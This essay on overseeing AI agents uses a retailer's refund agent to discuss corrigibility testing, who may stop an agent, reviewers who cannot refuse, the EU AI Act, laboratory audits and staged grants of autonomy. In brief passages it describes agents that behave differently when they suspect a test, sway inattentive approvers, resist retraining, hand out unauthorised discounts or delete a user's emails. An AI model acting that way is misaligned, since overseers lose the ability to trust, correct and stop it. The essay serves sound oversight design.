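The retailer can test whether its agent follows corrections in its own systems. It can change an instruction halfway through a long case, tell the agent to stop, and check the payment log to see what the agent did. It can have a fake customer issue the same orders, which the agent should ignore. It can count how many refunds above $50 the agent passed to a clerk and how many it tried to pay on its own. These tests don't require access to the model's internal activity, and the retailer should repeat them whenever the supplier changes the model or somebody rewrites the agent's instructions.

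Records of real work are especially valuable because the agent has less reason to think it is being tested. Whenever a manager corrects the agent during real work, the retailer can record the change the manager intended and the change that resulted. A control probe can approximate these conditions if it uses the usual channel, an ordinary case and a correction that a manager might make.

Such checks cannot rule out rare failures. If the agent follows 300 corrections out of 300, the retailer can be 95% confident that the agent ignores fewer than about 1% of corrections like those. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the retailer would need about 30,000 corrections without a failure, more than most companies would make in years. Even then, it would learn little about kinds of correction it had never tried. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine,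 for every agent that somebody may have tampered with, whether it will ever violate the conditions for corrigibility, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

The retailer depends on the developer for the rest. Only the developer knows how it trained the model and can search millions of transcripts for rare violations, and usually only the developer can examine the model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test. The retailer can ask how often each version oversteps its limits, whether that changes when the model suspects a test, and what went wrong in real use. It can also ask whether outsiders have checked the answers, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk from its models. If the developer can't say how suspecting a test affects the model's behaviour, the retailer shouldn't assume that a low violation rate in the developer's tests predicts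 a low rate in its own refunds.

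## Who has the authority to intervene

Even if a refund agent obeys every correction, someone still has to correct it. Suppose a support clerk notices on Friday evening that the agent keeps paying a customer who has already had ten refunds. The clerk tells the shift supervisor, who emails the manager responsible for the agent, but the manager is away until Monday. The agent would stop if any of them told it to. But the clerk and the supervisor don't know whether they are allowed to stop it, so neither does, and it keeps paying refunds all weekend.

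### From a warning to a decision

An organisation has authoritative corrigibility if it can turn a well-founded challenge into a decision that changes practice. According to *Who Can Change Course?*, people need a way to put their evidence on record and get it to someone responsible. That person must give a reasoned answer that others can review, and must have the practical power to carry it out.

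A manager can decide to keep the agent running after a complaint and still meet the definition, provided that the manager documents the reasons and safeguards and somebody can reopen the decision. A panel that studies complaints every month does not meet the definition if its findings never reach the people who control the agent.

The paper illustrates the idea with two hypothetical hospitals. In the first, an oversight committee can order the hospital to suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe service to fall back on. If the system decides which scans doctors read first, the committee may have to choose between a faulty ranking and no ranking at all. Giving the committee more legal power would achieve little, because the hospital needs a working fallback. The second hospital could easily switch to another system, but nobody there has a duty to consider a well-founded challenge,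 so it needs a rule about who must answer one.

A contract that lets the hospital leave its supplier is weak evidence that it could do so in practice. Better evidence would be a tested data transfer, a funded plan for keeping the service going, and staff who still know how to do the work.

A warning can fail because nobody records the problem, or because the record reaches only people who can't act on it. *Who Can Change Course?* cites research on corporate AI ethics staff, who may recognise a risk but have no authority to make decisions and may suffer personally for raising it. A warning can also fail because the person in charge knows about the problem and chooses to do nothing. A better reporting system won't fix that, but requiring them to record their reasons would at least let somebody else examine the choice.

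The paper reviews other people's work, mostly about governments and public services, and does not test whether organisations with these features correct mistakes faster. Knight Capital's failure fits the argument, since its technicians had access to the servers but no guidance on when to disconnect them. The retailer can check its own position by tracing a few real complaints from the clerks who made them to any changes that resulted. It should also check the reasons for those changes, because dropping an agent after the supplier raised its price would not show whether anyone listened to the clerks.

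### Reviewers who cannot say no

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person appears to supervise a system but cannot in practice exercise independent judgement. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority, a reason to object, or protection from the consequences of objecting.

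At the retailer, one clerk might have plenty of time but no access to the courier's photographs. Another might see that a refund is wrong but need a supervisor's signature to refuse it. A third might be able to refuse it, but the last clerk who held up an important customer's refund lost the best shifts. Each case would appear in the records as a human approval, and more training would not help any of the three clerks.

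Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions, access to the original evidence, and clear ways to override the system or escalate a case. They also want one named person to answer for the safety of the whole system, because responsibility tends to disappear when different companies supply the model, the software around it and the data. They base their argument on earlier research and do not estimate how common fictional oversight is.

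A lack of time is fairly easy to measure, but authority and protection are harder because a job description can include both even if the clerk has neither in practice. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest checking past cases to see whether reviewers were able to change the outcome. The retailer could also ask clerks privately which refunds they approved despite thinking them wrong, and why.

### Dividing the authority

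The retailer needs to settle who may do what before anything goes wrong. One workable division is:

| Role | At the retailer | Can do alone | Needs someone else to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service | Correct the agent's instructions within agreed limits | Review those corrections |
| Reviewer | Clerk whose pay does not depend on approvals | Refuse a refund or escalate it | Change the agent's instructions |
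| Operator | Supervisor on duty | Pause the agent or withdraw its payment permission | Restart it |
| Senior decision-maker | Operations director | Decide whether to restart | Investigate the fault |

The agent's owner is also accountable for faults in parts the retailer bought from someone else. The owner usually wants the agent to succeed, which helps with day-to-day work but makes the owner a poor judge of the agent's safety.

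The operator should be able to stop the agent without asking anyone, because a mistaken stop normally does much less harm than a mistaken delay. If the agent handles 60 requests an hour, stopping it unnecessarily for half an hour delays about 30 customers. If it were requesting $8,000 of bad refunds an hour, waiting half an hour for permission could cost $4,000. When an agent's work is dangerous to interrupt, the operator needs instructions on which kind of stop to use.

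Restarting an agent is less urgent than stopping it, because the loss has already stopped and there is time to look for the cause. But a growing queue of complaints gives the operator and the owner a reason to hope that the fault has gone. Before approving a restart, the senior person should therefore see a written account of what happened, what somebody changed, and how they tested it. That person also needs a deputy, because the supervisor will hesitate to stop the agent if only the director can restart it and the director is on a flight.

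A small company that can't spare four people could let the owner act as operator, since stopping the agent too readily does little harm. It should try hardest to keep the owner from reviewing the agent's payments or approving its restart. If it has nobody else, an outside accountant could check a sample of refunds each month.

### How targets undermine reviewers

A manager can take away a clerk's authority without changing any rule, by setting a target that leaves too little time for proper checks. Suppose a proper check takes 3 minutes and approving a request unread takes 20 seconds. In an eight-hour shift with no breaks, a clerk can check 160 requests properly. If the target is 200, the clerk can reach it only by approving at least 45 unread. If the clerk reviews for only 70% of the shift, as the earlier workload ceiling suggests, that rises to 99, about half the target. The manager has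 never told anyone to skip a check and may not realise that the target requires it.

Targets also discourage refusals if refusing takes longer. A clerk who approves a refund is finished, while one who refuses it may have to write an explanation and deal with an angry customer. If each counts as one completed case, refusing slows the clerk's progress toward the target. The retailer could give refusals more credit for the time they take, but paying a bonus for each one would encourage clerks to refuse valid claims. It is probably better if pay doesn't depend on how many refunds a clerk approves or refuses.

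Operators face a similar problem with false alarms. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a suspicious pattern is a real fault that would cost $20,000, and stopping the agent costs $3,000 in disruption. Carrying on has an expected cost of $6,000, so the operator should stop the agent, even though seven out of ten such stops will prove unnecessary. If the manager complains after each unnecessary stop, the operator will soon start waiting for more evidence. The retailer should judge a stop by what the operator knew at the time.

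### Finding authority that nobody uses

Override records help the retailer estimate the agent's error rate. They can also show whether people use their powers, so they should cover stops as well as refused refunds.

Suppose that in three months the retailer's monitoring raised 12 alerts that met its written conditions for a stop. The operator stopped the agent at once in two cases, phoned a manager first in seven, and did nothing in three. The operator has the authority on paper but evidently doesn't feel free to use it. If each call took 35 minutes and the agent was requesting $8,000 an hour in bad refunds, each delay would have let through about $4,700 in bad refunds.

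A record with no stops is harder to interpret. *Who Can Change Course?* notes that an institution can keep a working route for correction even if no incident calls for it. The retailer therefore has to count the occasions when somebody should have intervened, as well as the interventions. If there were no such occasions, only a drill can show whether the route works.

What happened after an override also matters. Suppose clerks refused 200 refunds and supervisors reversed 20 of those refusals, 16 of them for the retailer's 25 largest customers. The overall reversal rate seems reasonable, but the clerks may be misjudging the largest customers, or may not have the authority to refuse them. Somebody outside the sales department should read those 16 cases.

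Senior bodies can also leave their powers unused. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, has the power to request an outside review of the company's risk report but had not done so. That isn't necessarily a failing, since METR was already reviewing parts of the report, but requesting its own review would let the Trust choose the reviewer and the questions.

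### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will make some of these arrangements compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, decide to ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and the measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where people use it.

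Article 26 requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

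The word "authority" in Article 26 is the part of the two articles that most directly addresses the problem Kasneci and Kasneci describe. But neither article sets a minimum time for a review, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A company could comply on paper by naming a trained clerk with the right to refuse, and then set that clerk a target of 200 cases a day. A regulator would need the company's records in order to show that the clerk had no real chance to use that right.

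Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but Gardhouse and colleagues explain that many will not be high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws cover. It can also be high-risk if its purpose falls within one of eight areas, including education, employment and the administration of justice. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally qualify, while the retailer's refund agent probably would not. The Act can also apply to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU.

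These duties have not started yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the hiring agent and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the EU's Council. A deployer that waits for the deadline will have run its agents for a year or more without the oversight the law already describes.

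### The White House accord

Writing software is not one of the Act's eight areas either, so Articles 14 and 26 will rarely apply to an AI laboratory that uses its own model to write code. The Act has separate rules for companies that make general-purpose models. In the United States, the most direct commitment on laboratories' internal oversight is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026.

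Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team that checks whether those controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then make its own assessment. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

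The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates the companies agreed in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same date. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

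The board committee is the most important layer because it can make the company repair a fault, if its members are willing to disagree with the chief executive. An auditor who finds a fault has no such power under the accord. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. A company that missed a deadline would suffer embarrassment and perhaps political pressure. In early 2027, it should be clear whether the companies have published anything an outsider can check, such as the auditor's name and the scope of the audit.

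### Outside reviewers at the laboratories

Some outside checking has begun. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

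The reason they agree matters as much as the agreement. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, the next model may not be safe, even if the company's oversight stays the same. A deployer that sees only "low risk" would miss this.

The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. Even an unused veto can distort the public's view, because reviewers may soften their criticism in advance and readers can't know whether another review went unpublished.

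METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) followed a closer examination that drew on extensive private data from Anthropic. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

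Anthropic had begun letting evaluators into its offices before METR published either review. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, the company announced that a METR team would have access much like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR staff have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The terms vary:

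| Arrangement | What the reviewers can see | What the company can do to the results |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part |
| METR's November review of Anthropic | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information, which METR may disclose |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Much of what an employee can | Require some redactions, but not veto publication |
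| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, treats the loss of the veto as the main news. It is an improvement because the evaluators can now tell the public about a problem that the company would prefer to keep quiet. They still can't order the company to stop training a model or withdraw one from use.

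Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is not independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. Gyges thinks the rules that govern financial auditors would disqualify many of them. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms. Those terms require evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, but this requirement does not cover social ties.

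The objection about authority seems the strongest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank supervisor represents a government that can give the bank orders. The October review counts in favour of METR's independence, because METR publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence when Anthropic could have blocked the criticism. METR's agreement with OpenAI gives it a second large company to watch, which makes the staffing concern harder to dismiss.

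Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a problem that more staff would not solve. Accountants can check a company's accounts against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could verify or refute. Cotra would like the evidence to be public so that more people can judge it. Until better methods exist, an auditor can establish whether a laboratory monitored its agents as promised, but must use judgement to decide whether the monitoring was enough.

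### Whom a correctable agent serves

The easier an agent is to correct, the more it serves whoever has the power to correct it. A dishonest manager could tell the refund agent to reject valid claims from customers who seem unlikely to complain again, or to pay refunds to a friend. Human clerks might refuse or report the manager, but an agent that accepts every change to its instructions would do neither. A laboratory or government with very capable agents could commit a much larger abuse without the cooperation of thousands of people.

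The theory of corrigibility doesn't answer this objection. The definition in *Corrigibility Transformation* covers any change made through a designated channel, whether or not the change is good. *Who Can Change Course?* treats legitimacy separately from capacity, because an institution can learn quickly even when its authority is poorly justified. The people who run technology companies are usually unelected, and a government with formal authority still has to justify how it uses a system.

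One response is to train agents to refuse harmful orders while still letting people stop them. This could protect the retailer's customers, because the manager rents the model and can't retrain it. It protects much less against the developer, who can train the refusals away if the model accepts modification. An agent that resisted such retraining would also resist a developer who was fixing a real fault. It would have to judge for itself who should be obeyed, and people might be unable to correct it if it judged wrongly.

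It seems safer to limit what each person can do. The retailer could let any supervisor stop the agent, let the owner make its rules stricter, and require a second person's approval to loosen them. Nobody should be able to turn off the log on their own. The software that controls permissions has to enforce these limits, because people can talk an agent out of them. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine and gave employees steep discounts when they asked, so customers with no authority over prices were in effect setting them. A later version added a second AI agent as chief executive, but at the Wall Street Journal's offices that system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

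Even the power to stop an agent needs some supervision. If the refund agent began flagging payments to the manager's friend, the manager could pause it to hide them. The operator should still be able to stop the agent immediately, but someone else should read their reason afterwards.

Requiring two people to approve a change makes abuse harder if each judges the change separately. Suppose each of two managers would wrongly approve a harmful change 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve it 1% of the time. If the second manager copies the first manager's decision half the time, this rises to 5.5%. If both report to the director who wants the change, the second approval may add no protection. The retailer could choose the second approver from another department, such as finance, and hide the first person's decision until the second has made theirs.

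The AI Act has a rule of this kind for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Under Article 14, a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work. Those are the settings where a wrong identification can deprive someone of their liberty and where they have the least power to object.

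Internal limits also fail if the company's leaders are the problem, because they can rewrite the rules and replace the second approver. Anthropic argues in its August risk report that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. An outsider could better test that claim if the company's leaders could not end the examination. The embedded evaluators can publish what they find, which would make a secret change riskier to order, but their access depends on the company.

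A public regulator could have powers that a company can't withdraw, and the EU has given its AI Office some of these powers. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that regulators have the expertise and money to oversee agents effectively, or the tools to intervene while an agent is acting. Someone could also misuse those tools, so courts and the public would need to be able to challenge the regulator's orders.

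## Deciding how much autonomy to grant

A retailer that wants to raise its refund agent's limit from $50 to $500 can measure how busy its clerks are, how many bad refunds they catch, how long it takes to stop the agent and how much money it recovers. It still has to decide what limit those measurements justify. It may give the agent too much freedom after a few good months, or respond to one embarrassing mistake by making clerks approve hundreds of payments that they won't read.

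### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role their design leaves to the user. It describes one research agent, with the same model and tools at every level, whose user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

At the lowest level of autonomy, the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. A collaborator shares the work with the agent, edits its plan and can take over any of its tasks. A consultant comments on the plan and answers the agent's questions, but can't take over directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for an important step. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

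The retailer's staff could have all five roles with the same agent:

| Role of the staff | What the refund agent does | What the staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Looks up an order when a clerk asks | Make every decision |
| Collaborator | Drafts replies to simple complaints while a clerk writes the difficult ones | Edit or take over any reply |
| Consultant | Investigates a suspected fraud and asks about the customer's history | Answer, comment and redirect |
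| Approver | Prepares a $300 refund and waits | Approve or refuse it |
| Observer | Tells customers where their parcels are | Read the log or shut the agent down |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a simple one can run unattended on a narrow task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency even if it runs all day unsupervised. The retailer can therefore make an agent safer by removing a tool as well as by supervising it more closely. If the refund agent does not need to delete accounts, removing that permission is better than asking a clerk to approve each deletion.

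The roles describe what the designer intended, and people may not do their part. A retailer's clerks who approve nearly everything, for example, are acting as observers even if they are called approvers. Feng and colleagues ask how to stop approvers from rubber-stamping requests, and whether a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. They also point out that if a simple approval is the only safeguard against a dangerous result, the agent is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

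### Why one agent needs several levels

Scales of this kind are much older than AI agents. In a well-known early example, the engineers Sheridan and Verplank defined ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels.

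The retailer should grant the refund agent autonomy separately for each class of action, even though a single rating for the whole agent would be more convenient. If that rating were based on the agent's most dangerous action, clerks would have to approve answers about parcels, and if it were based on the most common action, the agent could issue $500 refunds without approval.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) supports this by separating whether an agent may take part in an action from how independently the action can proceed. Its five levels let an agent only observe, recommend, act after approval, act alone within set bounds, or also delegate to other agents. The refund agent could act alone on a $40 refund but need approval for a $300 one. Delegation makes sense as the highest level because an agent that can pass its authority to sub-agents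 is harder to watch and to stop.

The retailer has to define the classes carefully, and can start with size, reversibility and the number of people affected. But a class defined as "refunds up to $50" would again let a customer collect $500 in ten payments. A better definition is "refunds that bring a customer's total for the week to no more than $50", which the payment system can enforce.

### Record, readiness and refusal

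AI companies, researchers and governments disagree about what should limit an agent's autonomy. Many favour graduated autonomy, in which people relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. OpenAI, for example, advises having a person review large refunds until confidence in the agent grows. This approach bases permission on evidence and lets a company start using an agent before knowing everything about it.

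Individual users already do something similar. Anthropic's 2026 study found that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt the agent more often. It also found that the agent stopped to check with the user more often as tasks became more complex. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the users' trust was justified. People who had a bad experience may have given up early, and those who stayed may have missed some of the agent's mistakes.

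Reid and colleagues focus more on the deployer. They argue that almost anyone can now deploy an agent, so whether an organisation should do so depends on its "governance readiness" and on whether the benefit justifies the risk. An organisation is ready if its ability to govern its agents keeps up with their complexity and scale. Two retailers could therefore be right to set different limits for the same agent with the same track record, because only one of them can stop it at night.

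Readiness also depends on who an organisation's agents will deal with. Reid and colleagues note that customers are starting to send their own AI agents to companies' websites, and that a company can't force those agents to identify themselves. A retailer that was ready for complaints from people may not be ready for software that files 200 complaints overnight and revises its claim after each refusal.

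The weakness of this position is that a company can mistake paperwork for readiness. It is easy to write a policy and form a committee, but neither shows that anyone can stop the agent. Seeded-error tests and timed drills are better evidence.

Some researchers think nobody should grant an AI agent full autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. They reviewed research and products, listed the benefits and risks for values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and judged how each would change with autonomy. They concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up control. An inaccurate model might make a simple agent choose the wrong tool, but in an agent that works in many steps, each error can cause others. An agent with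 complete freedom to write and run code might also override human control. The researchers prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

Their argument is qualitative and doesn't estimate how often such harm would happen or make clear which agents it rules out. On their scale, any agent that creates and runs new code belongs at the top, and coding agents do this every day. If a sandbox counts as a predefined constraint, most of those agents are acceptable, and the disagreement with Feng and colleagues becomes small. Feng and colleagues think full autonomy usually carries more risk than benefit, but may be justified in a closed environment or where a person's intervention would make the result worse. The incidents at Anthropic are a warning about relying on closed environments, because the company believed its test environments were closed when they were not.

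The retailer can combine these positions. The agent's record helps it estimate how often the agent goes wrong, and the retailer's readiness determines how much of the resulting damage it can prevent. It should refuse autonomy for actions whose worst result would be unacceptable, however good the record looks. But readiness has to come first, because a company whose reviewers miss most errors can't tell whether the agent's record is good.

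Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority combines several of these ideas in its 2026 Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Reid and colleagues recommend the framework to deployers, alongside guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of Australia and its intelligence partners. The authority asks organisations to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, and names four kinds: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything beyond limits the user has set. At the retailer, these might be a $500 refund, an account deletion, a sixth refund in one week, and a purchase above a customer's stated budget. The authority also wants organisations to keep checking after deployment that the agent works as expected. In a case study of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, it recommends keeping kill switches in software that the agent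 can't tamper with. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is too much.

### An illustrative decision rule

The rule below is an illustration and comes from no law or published standard. An organisation lets an agent take a class of actions without approval only if it can show that:

1. the expected loss is tolerable;
2. the attention that the agent demands is below the reviewers' capacity;
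3. a stop takes effect before serious harm does.

The expected loss follows from quantities that a deployer can estimate:

expected daily loss = actions × harmful rate × (1 − catch rate) × (1 − share undone) × loss per harmful action

Imagine that the retailer has a second agent, which makes 2,000 price changes a day in the online shop. One in 1,000 is badly wrong, such as a $900 sofa on sale for $9, and costs $10,000 if nobody corrects it. The retailer manages to cancel the orders in half of the cases that its checks miss. If its checks catch 13.6% of the bad changes, as the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment did, the expected daily loss is

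2,000 × 0.001 × 0.864 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $8,640

At 89%, the catch rate of Anthropic's classifier in the same experiment, it falls to $1,100.

The retailer shouldn't use either figure, because those commands were plainly dangerous. In the test by Ji and colleagues, where the limits were vague, the classifier stopped only 19% of the harmful actions. At that rate, the loss would be $8,100. Besides improving review, the retailer could reduce the loss by delaying shipping. If the delay let it cancel the orders in 90% of the missed cases, the loss would be $1,728 even with the inattentive testers.

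Managers should decide how much loss is tolerable before they see the formula's result, or they will be tempted to accept whatever it is. A retailer that saves $3,000 a day with the agent might accept a loss of $1,100, provided that it bears the loss itself. But it has no right to risk its customers' safety or private information for the same savings.

The second condition rules out some arrangements that sound cautious. Having people check all 2,000 price changes for 3 minutes each would take 100 hours a day, but four clerks working eight-hour shifts at the 70% ceiling can supply only about 22. If software checked the changes instead and wrongly blocked 0.4% of the good ones, as Anthropic's software did on its own staff's work, people would have about ten blocked changes to review a day. Reviewing them would take half an hour, and randomly auditing another 100 changes would take five hours.

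For the third condition, the retailer has to compare the time its slowest drill took with the time before the harm becomes serious. If the warehouse ships orders two hours after customers place them, stopping the agent within 66 minutes of the first wrong price is soon enough. If the night shift needs three hours to stop it, the agent should change prices only during the day, or the warehouse should hold night orders until morning.

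All three conditions have to hold. A low expected loss doesn't compensate for a stop that comes too late, because the stop limits the damage if the estimate is wrong.

### Where averages mislead

An expected loss of $1,100 a day could come from frequent small mistakes. It could also come from a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of losing $1.1 million, which gives a 31% chance of at least one such loss over a year. A small retailer might survive the small mistakes but go bankrupt from a single $1.1 million loss. It therefore needs a separate limit on the largest loss it could suffer before a stop takes effect.

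Harmful actions may also happen together. An average of two bad price changes a day could mean 60 on one afternoon each month, when a supplier sends a file with misplaced decimal points and every copy of the agent makes the same mistake. The clerks would then have far more changes to cancel than usual, so they would undo a smaller share of them.

The formula multiplies averages, which works only if the checks are as good at catching expensive errors as cheap ones. Suppose that 90% of the bad price changes cost $1,000 and the other 10% cost $91,000, which still averages $10,000. If the checks catch 97% of the cheap errors and 17% of the expensive ones, the overall catch rate is still 89%. But the expected loss is $7,580 a day, nearly seven times what the formula gives. The retailer can avoid this underestimate by calculating the loss separately for each class of action and by including expensive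 errors in its seeded-error tests.

### What a clean record proves

A manager who has watched an agent complete 1,000 tasks without a failure may feel that it has earned more freedom. If the agent's failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%. For large n, that rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

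| Tasks without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Failures a day this allows in 2,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 |

So 1,000 price changes without a failure, half a day's work for the agent, show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. The true rate could still be three times the one in the example above. If the agent fails once, the retailer would need about 4,750 tasks instead of 3,000 to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

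These figures assume that reviewers notice every failure, but an agent can also build up an excellent record because nobody is checking it properly. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, a clean record of 1,000 tasks shows a failure rate below 0.6%. If they notice 13.6%, it shows only a rate below 2.2%, or up to 44 bad price changes a day.

The tasks also have to be independent and typical. A thousand refunds for the same faulty lamp in one week are closer to one test than to a thousand. And a record of $50 refunds is weak evidence of how the agent will handle $500 ones, because a higher limit gives dishonest customers a reason to try harder.

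A new model restarts the count for the same reason. It may be better on average but still fail on cases the old one handled well, and the bound applies only to tasks the new model has done. Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse if the developer changed the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment, although renewal could be quick after a minor change. The retailer could speed up its own checks by testing the new model on several thousand old complaints with known correct outcomes. This takes hours instead of weeks, but it can't show how the model handles a kind of complaint nobody has made yet.

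An agent's environment can change even if the agent doesn't. Reid and colleagues give the example of a reservation agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, it may be competing with dozens for the same few tables. They recommend updating the tests regularly and comparing the agent's behaviour with its own earlier behaviour. This comparison can reveal drift even when the original tests are out of date.

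### A staged grant for the refund agent

The retailer can raise the limit in stages. About 100 refunds a day fall between $50 and $500, and about 60 of those are for $150 or less. The numbers are invented, and another company would need different ones:

| Stage | What the agent may do with refunds over $50 | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare | Proposes each refund, but the clerk decides before seeing the proposal | 500 comparisons, with a supervisor's explanation of each disagreement |
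| 2. Approve | Prepares each refund and waits for a clerk | Clerks catch at least 75% of seeded errors, and every stop drill finishes within the one-hour hold on payments |
| 3. Pay up to $150 | Pays alone after the hold, once per customer per month | In 1,000 audited refunds, at most ten wrong payments and no attempt to get round a limit |
| 4. Pay up to $500 | Pays alone after the hold, within a daily total | A random tenth stays under audit, and the permission expires after 90 days unless somebody renews it |

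The stages start with the retailer's ability to detect and stop errors, because the record at stage 3 would mean little without that ability. At 60 refunds a day, the 1,000 audits take about 17 working days. The clerks save no time during that period, but customers no longer wait for approval.

A serious breach, such as splitting a payment to avoid the limit, is different from an ordinary mistake. Ten wrong payments in 1,000 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.7%. At that rate, the retailer would lose at most about $150 a day on 60 daily refunds of up to $150 each, which it can probably afford. It couldn't accept the same error rate for account deletions, so it leaves those to the clerks.

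Feng and colleagues suggest a test that could help the retailer choose a starting stage. The agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If it misses the accuracy target, a user may approve or reject its actions in the next round, give advice in the round after that, and so on until the agent reaches the target. The test measures the least help the agent needs to reach the target. It doesn't measure how much damage the agent does when it fails, so the retailer should use it alongside the decision rule.

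Before the first stage, the retailer should also test the whole arrangement in a sandbox. Reid and colleagues advise starting with few agents and a narrow range of actions, then adding more as trust in the controls grows.

The retailer should write down in advance what would make it withdraw a permission:

- If refunds in any hour reach three times their normal total, the payment system blocks them at once.
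- If the agent ignores a stop or gets round a limit, it loses its payment permission until somebody has investigated.
- If the supplier changes the model, or the retailer gives the agent a new tool, the agent returns to stage 1.
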